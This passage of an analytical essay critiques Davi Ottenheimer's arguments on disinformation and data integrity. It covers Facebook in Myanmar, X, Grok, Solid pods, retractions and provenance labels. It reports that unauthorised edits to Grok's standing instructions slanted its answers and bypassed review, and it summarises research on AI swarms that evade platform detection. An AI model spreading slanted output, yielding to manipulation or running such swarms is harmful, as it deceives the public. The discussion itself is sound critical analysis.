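Much of the case against the company stands. A Facebook executive admitted in 2018 that the company hadn't done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Douek (2018), in *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*, discusses *New York Times* reporting that members of Myanmar's military had spread hate propaganda and false news on Facebook over several years. This was a deliberate campaign by a state, so "attack" is the right word. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, quotes internal documents in which staff estimated that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech posted and about 0.6% of posts involving violence and incitement. Staff also wrote that they had no model that caught even a majority of "integrity harms".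 Facebook's engineers thus used "integrity" as broadly as Ottenheimer does, since hate speech needn't contain any false statement.

The case against Stamos personally is much weaker. The tweets that Ottenheimer quotes answer complaints about misinformation in general and don't mention Myanmar. He calls them part of a public relations campaign, but *Facebook’s Security Chief Says Critics Are Unfair. Is He Right?* (Roberts, 2017) described an 18-part outburst that was notable because technology executives rarely speak without their publicists' approval. *Facebook Must ‘Pick Sides’ When Confronting Moral Issues, Departing Security Chief Says* (Fleishman, 2018) reported on a March 2018 memo in which Stamos told colleagues that the company had to take sides on moral questions. Criminal liability would also require far more than a dismissive tone. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International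 Criminal Court, a person who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and Ottenheimer offers no evidence of that purpose.

Stamos later made an admission that supports Ottenheimer's general argument more than anything in the 2019 post does. CyberScoop's *Facebook's former security boss embarks on apology tour* quotes him as saying that fighting organised propaganda "was nobody's job at Facebook when it happened in 2016", which also spreads the blame across the company. The security team was watching for more technically sophisticated operations while Russia's Internet Research Agency posted some 80,000 pieces of divisive content, which reached about 29 million users directly. A team trained to look for intruders missed people who were simply posting, which is the neglect of integrity that Ottenheimer had complained of in 2017.

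In *Harms Detailed From Facebook Security Officer’s Inaction*, a 2021 follow-up on flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer says he had long warned Facebook about "data integrity vulnerabilities". He adds reports from other countries, including armed groups inciting ethnic violence in Ethiopia and labour traffickers recruiting in the Philippines. But he also includes Palestine, Afghanistan and Syria, where Facebook banned common words and erased posts that broke no rules. A stricter filter might have caught more incitement in Ethiopia, but it would probably have silenced more innocent people in Palestine. Stamos had made a similar point about the difficulty of filtering, and Ottenheimer doesn't address it.

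### X and Grok

His main post about Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X, is mostly about symbols. In flyingpenguin's *Twitter’s “X” Design Based on Nazi Swastika*, written in 2023 and updated until January 2025, he argues that the new logo derives from the swastika and that Musk's plan for an "everything app" repeats the Nazi policy of bringing all of society under party control. He is again arguing from resemblance, and a simpler explanation for the name is that Musk had called his online bank X.com in 1999. In the last update, Ottenheimer says Musk gave a Nazi salute at a rally, an accusation Musk dismissed as "dirty tricks".

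The post's only charge about how X treats information is that it threatened to sue researchers who had documented a rise in hate speech. X did sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate, accusing the group of taking data unlawfully and presenting it misleadingly. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024.

A change to Twitter's blue check mark fits Ottenheimer's theory much better, but he makes no use of it there. Twitter used to give the mark to prominent accounts after confirming who ran them, and under Musk it began selling it. Byline Times (2025) reports that the European Union fined X €120 million, partly because the paid mark misleads users about who is "verified" and exposes them to impersonation. The company changed what the mark meant, without any hack, while users went on trusting it in the old sense. Musk rejected the decision and called for the EU's abolition.

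X also carries Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Ottenheimer satirised it in March 2026 in flyingpenguin's *Pentagon’s Anti-Woke AI Immediately Designates Men As Primary Threat To National Security*, but the real incidents are a better test of his idea. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for changing the chatbot's standing instructions without approval. Three months later Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone had circumvented its review process and that it would add further checks.

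If xAI's account is accurate, these are integrity failures by the strictest textbook definition, because someone without permission altered text that the system relied on. If a manager had approved the February change, users would have received the same slanted answers, but the textbook definition would not count it as a failure. A rule that only authorised people may change the instructions protects the owner from employees, but it doesn't protect the public from changes the owner approves.

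Musk gave a different explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. According to PolitiFact, he said the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. If that's right, nobody needed to tamper with the system, and better control over who edits its instructions wouldn't have helped.

### Is it really the same as before?

Some recent research supports the modest version of Ottenheimer's continuity claim. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan. In India they also spoke to people who make the material, such as influencers and political consultants. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. The Taiwanese interviewees worried most about campaigns that make a narrative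 look more common than it is, which is an old propaganda technique. AI made propaganda more efficient to produce, especially across languages and formats, and helped it evade detection. The interviews show what people do and why, but not how common such propaganda is or whether it works.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026, makes the case for a sharper break. An AI swarm is a large group of AI-run accounts that coordinate and adapt while posing as separate people. Investigators of the campaign against Al Jazeera could look for clusters of accounts created at the same time, but a swarm could build up its accounts slowly, give each a different history and style, and change tactics when a platform started deleting them. The article is a forecast and doesn't measure a swarm's effect on elections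 or opinions.

Experiments show that conversations with chatbots can shift people's political opinions. A chatbot can reach millions of people, as print and film did, and also answer each person's objections, which used to require a canvasser going door to door. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only repeats what earlier technology did. But the experiments measure how persuasive chatbots can be, not how much disinformation people will make with them, since a charity could use the same ability honestly.

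## What defences does he favour, and would they stop disinformation?

Ottenheimer favours mostly technical defences. He wants signed records, data stores that people control, and a way to withdraw trust from whatever turns out to be false. He set out much of this with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Their essay is about making AI systems dependable and never mentions disinformation, so it leaves open whether these tools would help against a propaganda campaign.

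Both authors worked for Inrupt at the time, and they recommend Solid, the protocol behind Inrupt's products. Their argument may still be right, but their employer stood to gain from it, and the version on Schneier's blog doesn't mention the connection. Less than three weeks later, Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (2025) presented the essay's four requirements as features of the company's "Agentic Wallets".

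They divide the Web's history by security priorities. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people mainly wanted to get information online, so availability came first. Confidentiality became the priority once shops and social networks were collecting personal data. They argue that integrity will matter most in a coming "Web 3.0", a decentralised Web in which AI agents act for people. This division is too simple, since according to the 2008 TaoSecurity post, attackers were turning to integrity at the start of the 2000s. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that an agent with access to a bank account can do more harm with bad data than a search engine can.

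The essay's four levels of AI failure are more useful because they at least give an engineer some idea of where to look. Training data may be corrupt or biased before anyone builds a model. The model can introduce errors even when the data is clean. During execution, someone may alter a working model, or conditions may change around it. At the output level, people may be unable to verify what the AI produced or trace where it went. Grok's altered instructions were an execution failure, while the Ebola T-shirts, if Ottenheimer's test was sound, probably go back to the training data.

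The authors then name four requirements, which are clearest in the medical example from their second essay, *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Granular access lets a patient show a cardiologist only her heart records. Authentication checks who is asking at every step. Transparent data ownership lets her see who used her records and when. Standard interfaces let any hospital's software read them. All four concern who handles the data, and none requires anyone to check whether the diagnosis is right.

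An anonymous reader of the first essay objected that clean inputs don't stop a generative model from inventing facts. The essay partly concedes this by listing the model as a level of failure, but its requirements don't address the problem. Schneier (2025) offers a partial reply in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, arguing that people who control their own data store can see what an AI assistant is using and correct it. This would help if the assistant had a patient's allergy wrong, but not if it invented a court ruling, because the error wouldn't be in the user's data. Catching that error would require the assistant to link to the ruling and someone to open the link.

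In his slides for *Privacy Preserving Solid LLMs* (2025), Ottenheimer adds trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that protect data even while a program is using it. They would keep the patient's records secret from the cloud company but would leave an invented ruling unchanged.

### Chess on Solid

Solid separates data from the apps that use it. Ottenheimer explained this with a game of chess in *16 Davi Ottenheimer, Inrupt*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet. If Ana and Ben are playing, each has a web identity and a pod, which may sit on a home computer or with a hosting company, and each gives a chess app permission to use the pod. The app writes Ana's moves to her pod and Ben's to his. To draw the board, it reads the moves from both pods and puts them in order. If Ana and Ben get tired of the app, they can continue the same game in a different one.

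On an ordinary chess site, the company holds the record, and players who leave may lose it. Social networks control people's posts and contacts in the same way. With pods, users could take these to a rival, and the panellists in EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026), a webinar on Solid, hoped that people would also choose their own recommendation algorithms. An owner who changed the meaning of a check mark, as Musk did, would then risk losing users who could take their data with them. The platform would still have some power, because it would decide what its own app displayed, and people tend to stay where their friends are.

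If Ana withdraws the first app's permission to read her pod, it can't read her new moves, but it may have copied the old ones. The panellists acknowledged that "there is no technical prevention of copying". They rely on machine-readable contracts and audit records, which could give a user evidence for a lawsuit.

The chess example has a flaw that matters more for integrity. Users can edit what is in their pods, and in Ottenheimer's version each player stores only their own moves. Suppose Ben moves his king on his second turn, and Ana's queen takes a pawn and checkmates him. Ben could later replace the king move in his pod with a knight move that leaves Ana's queen open to capture. The record would then show her losing her queen instead of winning the game. To prevent this, the app could have each player sign every move together with a hash of the game so far, and give the opponent a copy.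 The signatures would make later changes detectable, which storing the moves in pods does not do by itself.

Pods don't stop fake accounts either, since one person could open 300 of them. Peter Galbavy, a reader of Schneier's blog, asked whether anyone could now claim to be an admiral with a law degree. Pods do address that problem, because a degree stored in one would need a university's signature. The equivalent for fake accounts is a credential showing that the holder is a real person with only one account. Another reader, pseudon, suggested a version that differs from site to site, so that companies couldn't connect a person's accounts. Such a credential would probably hinder an AI swarm more than anything in the essays. But some institution has to issue it, and that institution could shut out people who have no identity documents or who are hiding from their government.

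Other readers argued that authenticity and reputation matter as much as integrity. The essay partly covers authenticity, because its definition of integrity includes a trustworthy source. It covers reputation less well. Signatures can show that the same person wrote a hundred posts, which lets that person build a reputation, but readers still have to judge whether the posts were any good.

Solid has also been slow to catch on. Inrupt's *Gen AI will fail until we hold it accountable* (2023) called it "an open Web standard usable today" and attributed it to W3C, the Web's main standards body. The panellists at the July 2026 webinar said that a W3C working group was making Solid a recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard, and that most hosted pods were still experimental environments for developers. One questioner had signed up for a pod in 2018 and lost it in 2020 when the service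 suddenly closed. The panellists were more hopeful about AI assistants, which need somewhere to keep personal data, and Inrupt is building one called Charlie.

### Withdrawing a claim

Ottenheimer called for revocation as a defence in his 2026 flyingpenguin post on the retracted ChatGPT study. Revocation works for website certificates because each one identifies the authority that signed it. If someone steals that authority's key, browsers that learn the key has been revoked can reject every certificate signed with it, without anyone inspecting the sites one by one.

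Some of the tools for doing this with published research already exist. The Retraction Watch Database listed over 66,000 retractions by August 2026, and it is now part of Crossref, the registry that publishers use to identify papers. A publisher could therefore check its reference lists against the database automatically.

However, a reference list doesn't show whether a paper relied on a study it cites. Authors would have to record that, and how much weight the study carried in any calculation. Software could then alert authors whose results were in doubt. Someone would have to redo the analysis by a deadline, and editors would need a rule for authors who never reply. Withdrawing the citing papers automatically would be reckless. If ten papers cited each of the 262 in Springer Nature's journals, one retraction could lead to the withdrawal of as many as 2,620 more, many of them sound.

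Even the first step can be very slow. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported that a *Lancet* journal had retracted a COVID-19 paper nearly two years after its own authors asked for a correction. Better software wouldn't have helped them much, but incentives involving money and prestige might. An earlier edition (2025) reported that the data company Clarivate would stop counting citations to retracted articles in journals' impact factors. Journals will then gain less from a discredited paper that people keep citing.

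Revocation is even harder outside research. A rumour has no reference list, and someone who read a false story in May is unlikely to look it up again in June. Someone would also need the power to revoke, and a government with that power could use it against true stories.

### A forged video and an honest mistake

Suppose that two days before an election, a forged video shows the mayor telling residents that voting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. The obvious defence is a provenance label. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard that lets a camera or editing program attach a signed history to a file. If the forger changes the day in a genuine labelled video, the file no longer matches its signature. A clip made from scratch can't carry the city's signature unless the forger steals the city's key, which the city could then revoke.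 Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, warns that a forger could more easily sign with a lookalike identity, much as fraudsters register misspelt web addresses.

Attaching no label is easier still. The C2PA guidance describes adoption as opt-in, and Collomosse (2024) notes that some platforms strip the labels from uploads. An invisible watermark can help recover a lost label, but a determined forger can remove the watermark or copy it onto another picture. Some newer devices, such as Google's Pixel 10 phones, attach labels to their photos, but older phones don't. For now, a missing label is weak evidence of forgery.

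Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* describes a future in which people assume that anything unverified came from an AI. That assumption would defeat the mayor's forger, but it would also discredit a bystander who filmed a real police beating on an old phone. In a 2024 essay, reposted in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "deepfake"*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders worried about the opposite mistake, that watermarks on AI images might lead people to trust images without them.

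*Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, discusses several other measures, including context annotations, which add information to a post. If somebody writes an annotation in time, residents could learn from it that the election is still on Tuesday, which is what they most need to know.

Suppose a father misreads a laboratory report, taking micrograms for milligrams, and posts that the water at his daughter's school is full of lead. He is who he says he is, his pod stores exactly what he wrote, and his signature is valid, so the post passes every check even though it is untrue. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* likewise notes that provenance labels aren't a tool for checking facts.

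The technology can still help correct him. If he links to the laboratory's signed report, a neighbour can open it and notice the units. When he fixes the post in his pod, any app that reads it from there will show the new version, but screenshots and copies will stay wrong.

A signature can also make a false statement more convincing. In their Schneier on Security essay on Solid, Schneier and Ottenheimer cite the death of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot during a raid on her home in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2020. They attribute her death to a raid on "the wrong house based on bad data". But the police went to the address on their warrant, and in 2022 a detective pleaded guilty to conspiring to falsify the affidavit used to obtain it. The affidavit was a genuine, sworn document, and it claimed that a postal inspector had confirmed part of the story. Calling the inspector would have been more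 useful than checking the signature.

### Loyalty and institutions

All these tools assume that people want to know what is true. On 4 February 2025, two months before his first essay with Ottenheimer appeared on his blog, Schneier on Security, Schneier wrote there that people share memes and clips to show that they are "on the same team". He argued that truth is secondary, so fact-checking doesn't work and "the demand side is the real problem". He was commenting on an analysis of AI use in the 2024 elections. It found that half the uses weren't deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

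Renée DiResta, an expert on online manipulation, made a similar point at an event held by a group that promotes provenance labels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and the Battle for Digital Trust*, she called the labels valuable but said they don't stop people from taking material out of context or sharing whatever suits their identity.

Ottenheimer and Schneier come closest to a reply in a third essay, Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*. They write that nobody on the big platforms feels responsible for whether what circulates is true, but that people who own their data will look after it as homeowners look after a house. This is plausible for medical records, because a patient suffers if hers are wrong, but much less so for a false meme, which does no harm to the person who posts it and may please her friends.

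A better reply, which they don't make, is that plenty of disinformation is aimed at people who badly want the truth. The German officers who believed the Mincemeat papers didn't do so out of loyalty to anyone in Britain. An editor who receives the mayor's video also wants to know whether it is real before publishing it, and a valid signature or a call to the city would help.

Gavin Wilde, a former US National Security Council official who worked on Russia and election security, would put more weight on the call. In *Pyrite or Panic* (Wilde, 2025), he favours institutional safeguards against deepfakes over digital ones. *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) traces fakery in audiovisual media over the centuries and discusses how law and policy could rely less on technology. Wilde starts from much the same history as Ottenheimer but favours a different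 remedy.

Courts show how an institutional safeguard can work. Lawyers often need a witness to vouch for a photograph, and the other side can question that witness. Ottenheimer's Kansas case also supports Wilde, because throwing out the fraudulent election returns in 1857 took a governor with authority over them. The equivalent for the mayor's video would be an election office that answers the phone and can get a denial onto local radio within the hour.

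This only works if people trust the office. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions that validate them, and those institutions are eroding. This is a problem for both Wilde and Ottenheimer, because residents who think the election office is corrupt will reject both its denial and its signature. Schneier and Ottenheimer admit that integrity "depends heavily on social factors", but the ones they discuss are mostly company priorities, staff skills and regulation. They don't explain how an office that has lost the public's trust could regain it.
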